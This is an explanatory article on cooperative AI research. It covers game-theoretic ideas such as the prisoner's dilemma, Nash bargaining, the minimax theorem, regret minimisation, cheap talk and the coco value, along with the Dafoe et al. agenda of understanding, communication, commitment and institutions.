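# Teaching AI systems to cooperate, compromise and explain themselves: research beyond zero-sum games such as chess

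## How cooperating with people differs from beating them at chess

Cooperative AI is the branch of artificial intelligence research that looks for ways to help people and machines improve their joint welfare. Researchers in this field study situations in which two parties could both do better by working together but may fail to, because they distrust each other or cannot agree on how to share the gain. This problem arises when a car joins a motorway with other cars already on it, or when a program haggles over a price for its owner. The problem never arises in chess, because anything that helps one player hurts the other.

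In January 2018 Jacob Crandall, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University in Utah, and his colleagues announced S#, a program that learns to cooperate with a partner and exchanges short messages with it. Computers already played games like chess very well, and the team asked whether people could also teach them to compromise. Crandall added that a machine would have to "articulate" what it was doing. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) observed that researchers had often measured progress in AI by victories over people at checkers, chess, poker and Go. Other work had built machines that serve as teammates and share a person's goal. Driverless cars and trading programs mostly fall in between, because they act for an owner among people and machines with different goals.

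### Three kinds of game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's outcome depends on the other players' actions as well as their own. A player's payoff is the value of the outcome to that player. Games differ in how each player's payoff changes with the others' payoffs.

In a **zero-sum game**, whatever one side gains, the other loses. Two children dividing the last piece of cake are playing a zero-sum game if each values every crumb equally, because any extra cake for one means that much less for the other. Chess is also zero-sum if a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0.

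In a **common-interest game**, all players receive the same payoff, so they only need to coordinate. Suppose two friends with dead phones lose each other in a railway station. They don't care whether they meet under the clock or at the ticket office, as long as they both go to the same place. They have nothing to bargain over, but they can still fail to meet. "Meet under the clock" would be a convention, one of several ways to coordinate that work equally well, and it helps only if both friends follow it.

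In a **mixed-motive game**, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Drivers merging on a motorway all want to avoid a collision, but each would like to go first. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a harder version, in which a car in busy traffic needs to cross several lanes and a driver in one of those lanes will make room only if the car does not stay there. Both could accept that bargain, but the driver has to rely on a promise that the other car could break as soon as it has the space. The paper also reports that self-driving cars which coped well with other autonomous vehicles have struggled with assertive human drivers, even those who only inch forward at a junction.

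Games of pure conflict are rare, at least in theory. The smallest interesting games have two players with two moves each, which gives four possible outcomes. Each player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, so there are 576 pairs of rankings, and ignoring how the moves are labelled leaves 144 distinct games. In the vast majority of these, as Dafoe and colleagues point out, the players have some interest in common. Adding a third player usually makes pure conflict impossible, because two players can gain by joining forces against the other. Even when two players rank the outcomes in opposite order, the game may not be zero-sum. Suppose one outcome gives Anna 10 and Ben nothing, and another gives Anna nothing and Ben 1. They disagree about which is better, but if Anna can give Ben 2 of her 10, both prefer the first. The count of 144 treats every game as equally likely, which may not be true in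 real life, but it does show that only unusual payoffs leave no room for cooperation.

### The prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and taking turns

The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. *Computers can do more than win at chess* (Snow, 2017) gives a version in which two prisoners who betray each other serve two years each, and two who stay loyal serve one year each. A prisoner who betrays a loyal partner gets an even shorter sentence. The table below uses points instead of years, so higher numbers are better. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player choosing the row.

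| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better either way, so two players who reason like this earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. The players' combined payoff is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Because their choices change the total, the game is not zero-sum.

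In a social dilemma such as this game, each player is tempted to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off if all do it. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) distinguishes two motives for defecting, greed and fear, both of which are present in the prisoner's dilemma. Greed is the hope of taking advantage of a cooperator, which earns two extra points in the table (5 instead of 3). Fear is the worry about cooperating alone, and a player who defects to avoid this gains one point (1 instead of 0).

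The game of Chicken involves greed but not fear. Two drivers head towards each other on a single-lane road, and each can swerve or keep going. A driver who keeps going while the other swerves does best. If neither swerves, they crash, which is the worst result for both, so a driver facing a determined opponent should swerve. *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014), a comparison of people with learning programs, describes the game's equilibria, in which the players choose opposite actions. There are two, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. On real roads, people often resolve this conflict. Shirado et al. (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, note that drivers tacitly agree to take turns giving way at junctions.

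Crandall's group built the Block Game, which rewards players who take turns getting the higher score. Two players share nine blocks and pick one at a time until each has three. A valid set earns the sum of the numbers on its blocks, and an invalid set loses points. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the 2018 article, reports that the players can settle for 18 points each or average 25 each by alternating who collects all the square blocks, which earns that player 40 and the other 10. The better arrangement requires one player to accept 10 first and trust the other to return the favour. It can also collapse if one player takes a block that the other needs to complete a set and the other retaliates, leaving both with negative scores.

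### Scoring a compromise

"Cooperation" has an obvious meaning in the prisoner's dilemma and a much vaguer one in the Block Game. To compare games, Crandall and colleagues used a definition from the mathematician John Nash. Each player has a maximin value, the payoff that player can guarantee whatever the other does. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each could get without agreement, and the group took the maximin value as that fallback. Writing $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the average payoffs and $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the maximin values, the players should look for the largest value of

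$$(u_1 - v_1)(u_2 - v_2).$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator may get 0, while a defector always gets at least 1. The maximin value is therefore 1 for both players.

| Arrangement | Average payoffs | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate in every round | 3 and 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| The players take turns at exploiting each other | 2.5 and 2.5 | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 |
| Mutual cooperation alternates with rounds in which one player, always the same, exploits the other | 4 and 1.5 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
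| Both defect in every round | 1 and 1 | 0 × 0 = 0 |

Mutual cooperation scores highest. The arrangement in the third row produces more points in total than taking turns (5.5 against 5), but nearly all the gain goes to one side. It therefore scores lower, because the score multiplies the two sides' gains instead of adding them.

In the Block Game, the same rule favors turn-taking, since an average of 25 each beats 18 each. Turn-taking therefore counts as full cooperation there, but it is only second best, by a wide margin, in the prisoner's dilemma. A program that has only learned to alternate, or to always choose the equal split, will get one of the two games wrong.

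The Nash solution is as much a convention among researchers as a discovery about fairness. Baumann points out that one party may consider it fair while another favours the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The two rules give the same result in a symmetric game such as the prisoner's dilemma, but their results can differ when the players' prospects differ. Each side may then sincerely see the other's offer as exploitation.

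### Repetition, talk and learning

A **repeated game** is the same game played many times by the same players, so that past conduct can bring reward or punishment. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 extra points in that round. If the partner defects from then on, the first player gets 1 point instead of 3 in each later round, so a single round of retaliation cancels that gain. A simple strategy based on such rewards and punishments is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move.

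**Cheap talk** means messages that don't themselves change anyone's payoff and don't bind the sender, so a player can propose that both cooperate and then defect. Crandall and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people still cooperated more in repeated games when they could talk. The group therefore let players send messages from a fixed list before each round. Neither player saw the other's messages until both had sent their own.

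Three computing terms recur in this subject. In **reinforcement learning**, a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more of a numerical reward. Baumann notes that the standard textbook setting has one learner and an environment with no other party in it. **Self-play** is training a program against copies of itself, so that its opponent improves as fast as it does. A **language model agent** is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that uses tools or makes moves in a game as well as writing text. It can engage in cheap talk in ordinary sentences.

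### What social skills are, and how to measure them

"Social skills" here means cooperating, compromising and explaining one's actions. A machine cooperates when it reaches and keeps to an arrangement that leaves both sides better off than they would be on their own. It compromises when each side prefers a different arrangement of this kind and the machine accepts one that is not its favourite. It explains itself when it enables its partner to understand what it is doing or about to do, and why. Dafoe and colleagues instead divide the subject into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

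Cooperation is the easiest of these skills to measure. Crandall and colleagues recorded the share of rounds in which both players chose the Nash bargaining solution, along with the points each player earned. They treated points as the measure of success and mutual cooperation as a way to earn them. In their third study with human participants, the two measures were closely correlated (0.909). Some of that correlation is expected because the Nash bargaining solution is by definition a good outcome for both players.

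Compromise is harder to grade. Baumann proposes Pareto optimality as a minimum standard, which means that no other available outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma fails this test, since both players would score 3 instead of 1 by cooperating. But an outcome of 5 for one player and 0 for the other passes, so a researcher must also choose a standard of fairness and use it to judge how the players divided the gain. The score also depends on the partner. No program can reach a cooperative outcome with a partner who always defects, so a low score in that case is little evidence of the program's skill.

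To measure explanation, Crandall and colleagues asked participants to rate on a five-point scale how clear their partner's intentions were and how useful the messages were. Researchers can also check whether a player's announced plan matches its next moves. These two measures can disagree, because a program may state its plan clearly and then do something else, or follow its plan while leaving its partner confused. A high rating for clarity is therefore weak evidence of honesty unless someone has compared the player's messages with its moves.

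### Why chess was the easier yardstick

Researchers who work on chess face almost none of these decisions. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the American mathematician Claude Shannon called the chess machine an ideal one to start with, because the rules define both the permitted moves and the ultimate goal, checkmate. His other reasons were that the problem was neither trivial nor hopeless, that people generally agreed good play required thinking, and that separate squares and pieces suited a digital computer. He hoped that a solution would help with more important problems, and he listed eight kinds of machine that might follow, none of which would have to reach agreement with another party. They included machines for routing telephone calls, translating languages and orchestrating a melody.

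Shannon's method depended on giving each position a single number. In principle this would be +1 for a won position, 0 for a drawn one and −1 for a lost one, but in practice it would be an estimate based on things like material, with a queen worth about 9 and a pawn 1. The program looks for moves that raise the number and assumes that its opponent will try to lower it. One number is enough for both players because their interests are exact opposites. In the prisoner's dilemma, each outcome needs two numbers, one for each player, and the rules don't specify how to trade one off against the other.

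Shannon also imagined a chess game between two players of unlimited intellect. After surveying the pieces for a moment, one would resign or offer a draw. Two equally gifted players of the Block Game would still have to settle who takes the squares first.

Baumann suggests that zero-sum games also attracted so much effort because they are dramatic, a researcher can test a program by checking whether it beat its opponent, and stronger opponents provide a natural series of harder lessons. Citations reflect this preference. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers about interactions between several agents. Around 10 to 15 per cent of the citations that machine learning and reinforcement learning papers made to such work went to studies of conflicting interests, against 2 per cent for economics papers and 4 per cent for other papers on multi-agent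 systems. The gap is wide, though Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that keywords are a crude way to classify papers. They also see some value in the work on pure conflict, since counterfactual regret minimisation, a technique that came out of research on poker programs, has improved the performance of algorithms in some mixed-motive games.

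## Theory: what is proved for zero-sum games and fails outside them

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, is why chess and poker programs can prepare for a match without knowing who the opponent will be. Émile Borel had posed the problem and, according to *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem*, communicated the first announcement of the result to the Academy of Sciences in Paris. The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games, and most of the security it provides disappears once the players' interests overlap.

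### The minimax theorem

A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing each move with a certain probability, as a poker player might bluff one time in five. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' mixed strategies and $A$ the table of the first player's payoffs. In the notation of MathWorld's *Minimax Theorem*, every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies satisfies

$$\max_x \min_y \, x^{T}Ay = \min_y \max_x \, x^{T}Ay = v.$$

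The left side is the most the first player can guarantee. The right side is the lowest limit the second player can put on the first player's winnings. The theorem is that the two are equal, and game theorists call this number $v$ the value of the game.

Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* illustrates this with a game in which Alice and Bob each choose red or blue. With one choice of stakes, Bob pays Alice the following amounts, where a minus sign means Alice pays Bob.

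| | Bob: red | Bob: blue |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: red** | 4 | −2 |
| **Alice: blue** | −6 | 4 |

If Alice had to announce her colour first, she would choose red and lose 2. If Bob had to announce his first, he would lose 4 with either colour. So when each player sticks to a single colour, there is a large gap between the highest payoff Alice can guarantee herself and the lowest payoff Bob can limit her to.

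The gap closes when both players choose at random with suitable probabilities. Suppose Alice chooses red with probability $p$. She averages $4p - 6(1-p) = 10p - 6$ if Bob chooses red and $-2p + 4(1-p) = 4 - 6p$ if he chooses blue. The lower of these averages is highest when they are equal, at $p = 5/8$, where both are 1/4. The same calculation for Bob gives red with probability 3/8, which limits his average loss to 1/4. The value of the game is therefore 1/4. Alice could tell Bob her probabilities beforehand without helping him.

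Two consequences make a programmer's work easier. John Nash noted in *Equilibrium Points in n Person Games* (1950) that each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, which need not be true in other games. Equilibrium strategies in two-player zero-sum games are also interchangeable. If Alice takes her half of one equilibrium and Bob takes his half of another, the result is still an equilibrium.

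Both follow from one short argument. Write $u(x, y)$ for Alice's average payoff, and suppose that $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ are both equilibria. Then

$$u(x, y) \ge u(x', y) \ge u(x', y').$$

The first inequality holds because $x$ is Alice's best reply to $y$. The second holds because $y'$ is Bob's best reply to $x'$, so it leaves Alice with no more than $y$ would. Swapping the two equilibria gives the same inequalities in reverse, so all these payoffs must be equal. Neither player can then gain by switching away from the pair $(x', y)$.

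A program can therefore compute one equilibrium strategy on its own and use it against any opponent. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that such a program cannot lose on average, provided that the rules favour neither side or the players swap sides. But it may not win on average either. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move a third of the time, and a program that does this only breaks even on average, even against an opponent who always chooses rock.

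### Regret and self-play

Large games have too many strategies for anyone to solve them as above, so poker programs approach equilibrium by playing against themselves and reducing their regret. Regret is the difference between what a player earned and what the best single fixed choice would have earned, with hindsight, against the same moves by the opponent. If the player chose $a_t$ in round $t$ and the opponent chose $b_t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

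$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u(a, b_t) - u(a_t, b_t)\right].$$

A simple way to reduce it is regret matching, which *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes. Each player starts by choosing among its moves with equal probability. After each round, it calculates how much better or worse each move would have done than its current strategy, and adds the difference to a running total for that move. In the next round, it picks moves in proportion to their positive totals. At the end, the program returns the average of each player's strategies over all rounds, because the latest strategies may keep cycling without settling.

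In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by departing from the average strategies. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) gives this as a well-known theorem. To see why it holds, let $\bar u$ be the average amount that Alice won from Bob during training. Because Alice's regret is small, no fixed choice of hers would earn more than $\bar u + \varepsilon$ against Bob's average strategy. Because Bob's regret is small, no fixed choice of his would hold the winnings of her average strategy below $\bar u - \varepsilon$. These limits are $2\varepsilon$ apart, so neither player can gain more than that by switching. The argument works because Alice's winnings are Bob's losses, so the same $\bar u$ appears in both limits. It fails when the two players have separate payoffs.

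Strategies converge faster when total regret grows more slowly. *Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization* (2025) gives a rate of convergence under which a hundred times more training brings the strategies ten times closer to equilibrium, if total regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds.

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) made this practical for poker by tallying a separate quantity, called counterfactual regret, at each decision point. The method solved simplified versions of Texas hold'em with up to $10^{12}$ states, a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. Brown and Sandholm later used a variant for Pluribus, a program that beat elite professionals at six-player poker. In training, Pluribus simulated a hand, reviewed one player's decisions, calculated what the other options would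 have earned, and shifted probability towards the options with higher regret. Its basic strategy took eight days to compute on one 64-core server and cost about $144 at cloud prices of the time.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, also learned by self-play, but it does not track regrets, so the theorem about average strategies does not explain its strength. Instead, it trained a neural network to estimate who is winning and which moves look promising, and it uses these estimates to search ahead from the current position. Brown and Sandholm show why this kind of search fails when players hide information. Suppose one player of rock-paper-scissors secretly moves first and looks one move ahead, assuming that the opponent will then play the equilibrium. Rock, paper and scissors all appear to be worth zero, so the player might as well choose rock every time, and an opponent who notices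 will answer with paper.

### More than two players

The guarantees no longer hold once a third player joins, even if the payoffs still add up to zero. Brown and Sandholm's example is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Players who space themselves evenly are in equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to do that. If each player independently works out one of these arrangements and takes a spot in it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced.

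A third player also makes it possible for two to gang up on one. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) presents a game in which player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack each other. In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes and the other two attack each other. Everyone scores zero, and no player gains by changing strategy alone. But if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0 instead, they each gain a point and player 0 loses two, despite still playing an equilibrium strategy.

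Pluribus won at six-player poker anyway, so a method can succeed without a guarantee. MacQueen and Wright offer an explanation. They prove that self-play strategies lose only a limited amount against new opponents if a game is close to a collection of separate two-player contests, and if equilibrium in the whole game implies near-equilibrium in each contest. Their experiments on Leduc poker, a much smaller game, suggest that self-play ends up in a part of the game where this is roughly true. Poker players are still rivals, however, and games in which players need each other are a harder case.

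### When both players need an agreement

Suppose Anna and Ben make parts that have to fit together. Each must choose standard X or standard Y before seeing the other's choice. The table shows their profits in thousands of pounds, with Anna's first.

| | Ben: X | Ben: Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: X** | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Anna: Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Choosing X together is an equilibrium, and so is choosing Y together. Anna earns 6 in the first and 2 in the second, so the game has no single value. The equilibrium strategies are not interchangeable either. If Anna chooses X and Ben chooses Y, both earn nothing, even though each has correctly computed an equilibrium strategy.

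Conflict makes this worse, but it also happens when the players' interests are identical. MacQueen and Wright use an even simpler game, in which both players get 1 if they choose the same letter and 0 if they don't. One program may learn in self-play to choose *a*, while another learns to choose *b*. Each program then scores 1 whenever it plays a copy of itself, but both score 0 when they play each other.

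Anna could instead protect herself as a chess or poker player would. By choosing X a quarter of the time, she guarantees herself an average of 1.5 whatever Ben does. Ben can guarantee himself about 1.33 by choosing X two-thirds of the time. These are their maximin values, and both are low, since agreeing on either standard would give each of them at least 2. These cautious strategies also don't form an equilibrium, because if Anna knew that Ben was playing safe, she would choose X every time and average 4.

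Self-play with low regret doesn't solve the problem. Outside two-player zero-sum games, the record of joint moves approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which no player would do better on average by always playing one fixed move. Traffic lights produce such a pattern by signalling some drivers to go while others wait. In training, the players' shared history can coordinate their moves in the same way. For example, Anna and Ben might learn to choose X together in half the rounds and Y together in the other half, which gives them averages of 4 and 3.

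Suppose each strategy is now taken out of training and paired with one from another training run. All that remains of Anna's strategy is choosing X half the time, and the same is true of Ben's. They make different choices in half the rounds, and their averages fall to 2 and 1.5. Anna would then do better by always choosing X, so they are no longer in equilibrium.

No "uncoupled" learning rule, in which each player adjusts without using the other's payoffs, reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists impossibility results of this kind among the known obstacles. There is also no known polynomial-time algorithm for computing an equilibrium directly in all two-player games that are not zero-sum.

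In the prisoner's dilemma, two players with low regret necessarily defect in most rounds, which leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. With the same payoffs as before (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one defects), defecting in any round earns at least 1 point more than cooperating. A player who cooperated in $k$ of $T$ rounds therefore has an average regret of at least $k/T$. If average regret falls to zero, so does the share of rounds in which the player cooperates.

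The regret calculation goes wrong because it holds the partner's past moves fixed. Suppose a player cooperates for ten rounds with a partner who uses tit-for-tat, and earns 30 points. Against those same partner moves, constant defection appears to be worth 50. But a player who had defected throughout would have earned 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 14 in all. Opponent-shaping algorithms are meant to correct this mistake by accounting for how their own moves affect what a partner learns. Regret minimisers also did poorly with the varied partners in Crandall and colleagues' trials.

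### Repetition and the folk theorem

A player who takes the partner's reactions into account may do better by cooperating. Suppose both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate until someone defects, and then defect for ever. The discount factor $\delta$ is the value now of a point earned in the next round. It may be below 1 because players are impatient, or because the game may end before the next round.

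Cooperating for ever is worth $3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = 3/(1-\delta)$. Defecting now earns 5, followed by 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad \delta \ge \frac{1}{2}.$$

At $\delta = 0.9$, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14, but at $\delta = 0.4$, cooperation is worth 5 and defection about 5.7. The threat of punishment is believable because mutual defection is itself an equilibrium, so neither player gains by returning to cooperation alone. The argument requires that the players don't know which round is the last. If they both knew, neither would have a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

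Unfortunately, the same kind of threat can support many other arrangements. Under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs that the game allows, as long as each player gets more than their maximin value. In the prisoner's dilemma, these include 3 each from mutual cooperation and 2.5 each from taking turns. If $\delta$ is above about 0.84, one player can even average 4 while the other averages 1.5. The player averaging 1.5 accepts this because the punishment would leave them with only 1.

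Two players can do badly even when each has a plan that would have worked well if both had followed it. Suppose Anna expects constant cooperation and will punish any defection forever, while Ben expects them to take turns exploiting each other, starting with him. Ben defects in the first round, as planned. Anna treats this as a betrayal and never cooperates again. When Ben's next turn to exploit her comes and she doesn't cooperate, he stops cooperating for good too, and both get 1 from then on.

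### What talk can change

Anna and Ben might have avoided this by talking first, but talking could not have improved both Alice's and Bob's prospects in the red-and-blue game. That game is still zero-sum when messages are added. Alice can still guarantee her 1/4 by ignoring what Bob says and using the same probabilities as before, and Bob can limit his losses to 1/4 in the same way, so the value stays at 1/4.

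Sobel's *Cheap Talk* (2007) summarises the standard model of cheap talk, in which a sender who knows some fact sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The message doesn't affect payoffs directly, but Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) argues that talk affects payoffs whenever people respond to it, and that a speaker who misleads a listener may suffer from the listener's mistake.

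In their example, a worker named Sally knows her own ability and applies to a firm with one demanding job and one undemanding job. If she would enjoy only the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she would claim high ability either way, so the firm learns nothing from the claim.

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the cases in between. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and she would like the firm to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. The firm can't trust an exact figure from her, because she would inflate it, but it can believe a vaguer message. Suppose "low" means an ability below 0.3 and "high" means anything above. The firm then assumes the average for the range she reports, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high".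 If Sally's true ability is 0.2, she would like the firm to believe 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully says "low". She can credibly use at most two such categories when she wants to add 0.1. If she wanted to add 0.25 or more, no message about her ability would be believable.

Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to what people say they intend to do. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I'm choosing X" passes both tests in the game of the two standards, because Anna gains nothing by misleading Ben about it. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once fails both, since a defector also wants a cooperative partner.

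In the stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. A hunter who promises to hunt stag and is believed does best to keep the promise, so it passes one test. But it fails the other, because a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits also wants the partner to hunt stag, which raises the rabbit hunter's payoff from 7 to 8. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise would not be credible. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the strength of this argument but suspected that talk would still help a good deal. The proposal to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same weakness, because someone who planned to defect in the first round would make it too.

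Even honest announcements can clash. If Anna says "X" while Ben says "Y", they are no closer to an agreement. But Farrell and Rabin cite a result of Rabin's that, with enough rounds of talk, each player in every plausible equilibrium expects at least what they would get in the other's favourite equilibrium. For Anna and Ben, that minimum is 2 each, which is more than their maximin values but may still leave much of the possible gain unrealised.

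There is also always an equilibrium in which nobody listens. If Ben ignores Anna's messages, she may as well send random ones, and if she sends random ones, he is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd for two people who share a language and have no reason to lie. They rule it out by appealing to how people ordinarily use words, which the payoffs alone do not determine.

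### Splitting a game into shared and competitive parts

If Anna and Ben can exchange money as well as words, theory gives a much more definite answer. Adam Kalai, then at Microsoft Research, and Ehud Kalai, a game theorist at Northwestern University, describe it in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011). If $A$ is the table of one player's payoffs and $B$ the table of the other's, then

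$$(A, B) = \left(\frac{A+B}{2}, \frac{A+B}{2}\right) + \left(\frac{A-B}{2}, \frac{B-A}{2}\right).$$

The first part is a common-interest game, in which both players receive the average of their two payoffs. The second is a zero-sum game, in which each player receives their own payoff minus that average. The cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, adds the highest payoff in the common-interest game to the minimax value of the zero-sum game.

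For the two standards, the calculation goes as follows.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Shared part, each | Competitive part, Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both X | 6, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Anna X, Ben Y | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anna Y, Ben X | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both Y | 2, 4 | 3 | −1 |

The best shared payoff is 4. In the competitive part, Anna does at least as well with X whatever Ben chooses, and Ben's best answer to X is Y, so the value of this part is 0. The coco value is therefore 4 for each player. They both choose X, which earns Anna 6 and Ben 2, and Anna then pays Ben 2.

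The split isn't always equal. In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. One makes $3 per customer and the other $1, and they share the customers equally if they go to the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If only the higher-margin seller went to the beach, they would earn $600 and $80, a total of $680. The shared part gives each seller half of that total, $340. The competitive part adds $100 to the higher-margin seller's share and subtracts $100 from the other's, so the final values are $440 and $240. To reach them, the higher-margin seller pays the other $160.

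Kalai and Kalai prove that this is the only solution that satisfies five conditions, including that no money is wasted and that giving a player an extra option never makes that player worse off. When money can change hands freely, the major bargaining solutions for these games coincide, so there is no longer a need to choose between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions discussed earlier.

The theory depends on side payments and binding agreements. If nothing obliges Anna to pay once she has her 6, Ben has good reason to refuse X. Drivers merging on a motorway usually cannot pay each other. The theory also assumes that an extra pound is worth the same to both parties, and it covers only two players, since the minimax value does not extend to three. In their longer paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai present the coco value as a fair settlement that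 an arbitrator might recommend, but they do not try to show that people actually reach it.

### Which equilibrium people expect

Contracts don't remove the need to choose among equilibria. Kalai and Kalai point out that games with voluntary commitments also have large sets of equilibria, and they propose their value as a focal point, a solution that stands out enough for each side to expect the other to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea famous by asking where two people should meet in New York if they had forgotten to arrange a place. The most common answer at the time was Grand Central Station. Someone who had never heard of the station could not have derived that answer from the payoffs.

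People may not be playing the game that the payoff table describes. Farrell and Rabin note that people lie less than theory predicts, and that in experiments with moderate stakes they treat the prisoner's dilemma as a game in which each player wants to cooperate if the other does. A program that takes the payoffs in the table literally would then prepare for the wrong equilibrium.

In the stag hunt, the better choice depends on these expectations. If a hunter thinks the partner will go after stag with probability $p$, hunting stag is worth $9p$ and hunting rabbits is worth $8p + 7(1-p)$. Stag is the better choice only if $p$ is at least 7/8. Garrido-Merchán notes that programs which learn independently, with some randomness in their choices, tend towards the less risky equilibrium in such games, which here is hunting rabbits. Two old friends might trust each other enough to hunt stag every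 time, but a program has to learn from people whether a stranger can be trusted that far.

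## The research agenda: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions

In December 2020, Dafoe and colleagues from DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the University of Waterloo proposed that AI researchers treat problems like these as a separate field. They defined it as research that helps people and machines improve their joint welfare. This definition takes everyone's preferences as given, so a researcher asks whether all the drivers on a road could do better than they are doing now, not whether a driver ought to be in such a hurry. An outcome counts as cooperation only if the parties could have ended up with something worse, so two cars that never meet are not cooperating just because they don't collide.

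In May 2021, Dafoe, Bachrach and four colleagues brought the call for research to a wider audience with *Cooperative AI*, a comment in *Nature*. They urged scientists to think of AI as "deeply social" and criticised the habit of building autonomous systems for environments with nobody else in them. Their central claim, as summarised in the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), is that research on other kinds of AI probably won't produce cooperative skill by accident. The 2020 paper by Dafoe and colleagues also led to the Cooperative AI Foundation, a $15 million charity that supports work on these problems.

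Dafoe and colleagues divide the necessary capabilities into four and illustrate each with a self-driving car.

### Understanding

The car has to predict what the people around it will do, so it needs to know their goals (a driver is trying to cross several lanes in a hurry), their beliefs (a pedestrian looking at a phone may not have noticed the car) and the local customs of the road. Dafoe and colleagues count a machine as understanding others if its behaviour adequately reflects such predictions, whether or not it reasons about them explicitly. A car that slows down before the pedestrian steps out would be an example.

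A small game shows how a lack of understanding can leave players worse off. Rosa and Carl are researchers choosing between problems C and D. Carl prefers C whatever Rosa does, while Rosa is happy with either as long as they work together. Rosa's payoff is listed first.

| | Carl: problem C | Carl: problem D |
|---|---|---|
| **Rosa: problem C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Rosa: problem D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

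If Rosa knows what Carl wants, she chooses C and both get 1. If she doesn't, suppose she thinks he will choose C with probability $q$. Choosing C is worth $q - 0.1(1-q)$ to her and choosing D is worth $1-q$, so she chooses C only if $q$ is above 11/21, or about 52 per cent. If $q$ is lower, she chooses D, and since Carl chooses C, she gets nothing and he gets 0.5. Both like the same outcome best, but they miss it because Rosa doesn't know what Carl wants.

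A machine could try to learn preferences by watching people, but behaviour often has more than one explanation. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, describes an example by Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose that over repeated rounds the second player has always refused less than $4. That player may be building a reputation to get better offers later, or may have committed to refusing unfair splits whatever happens. A machine that believes the first explanation will offer $1 in a single final round, and will get nothing if the second is true. Watching more rounds of the repeated game would not have shown which explanation was right.

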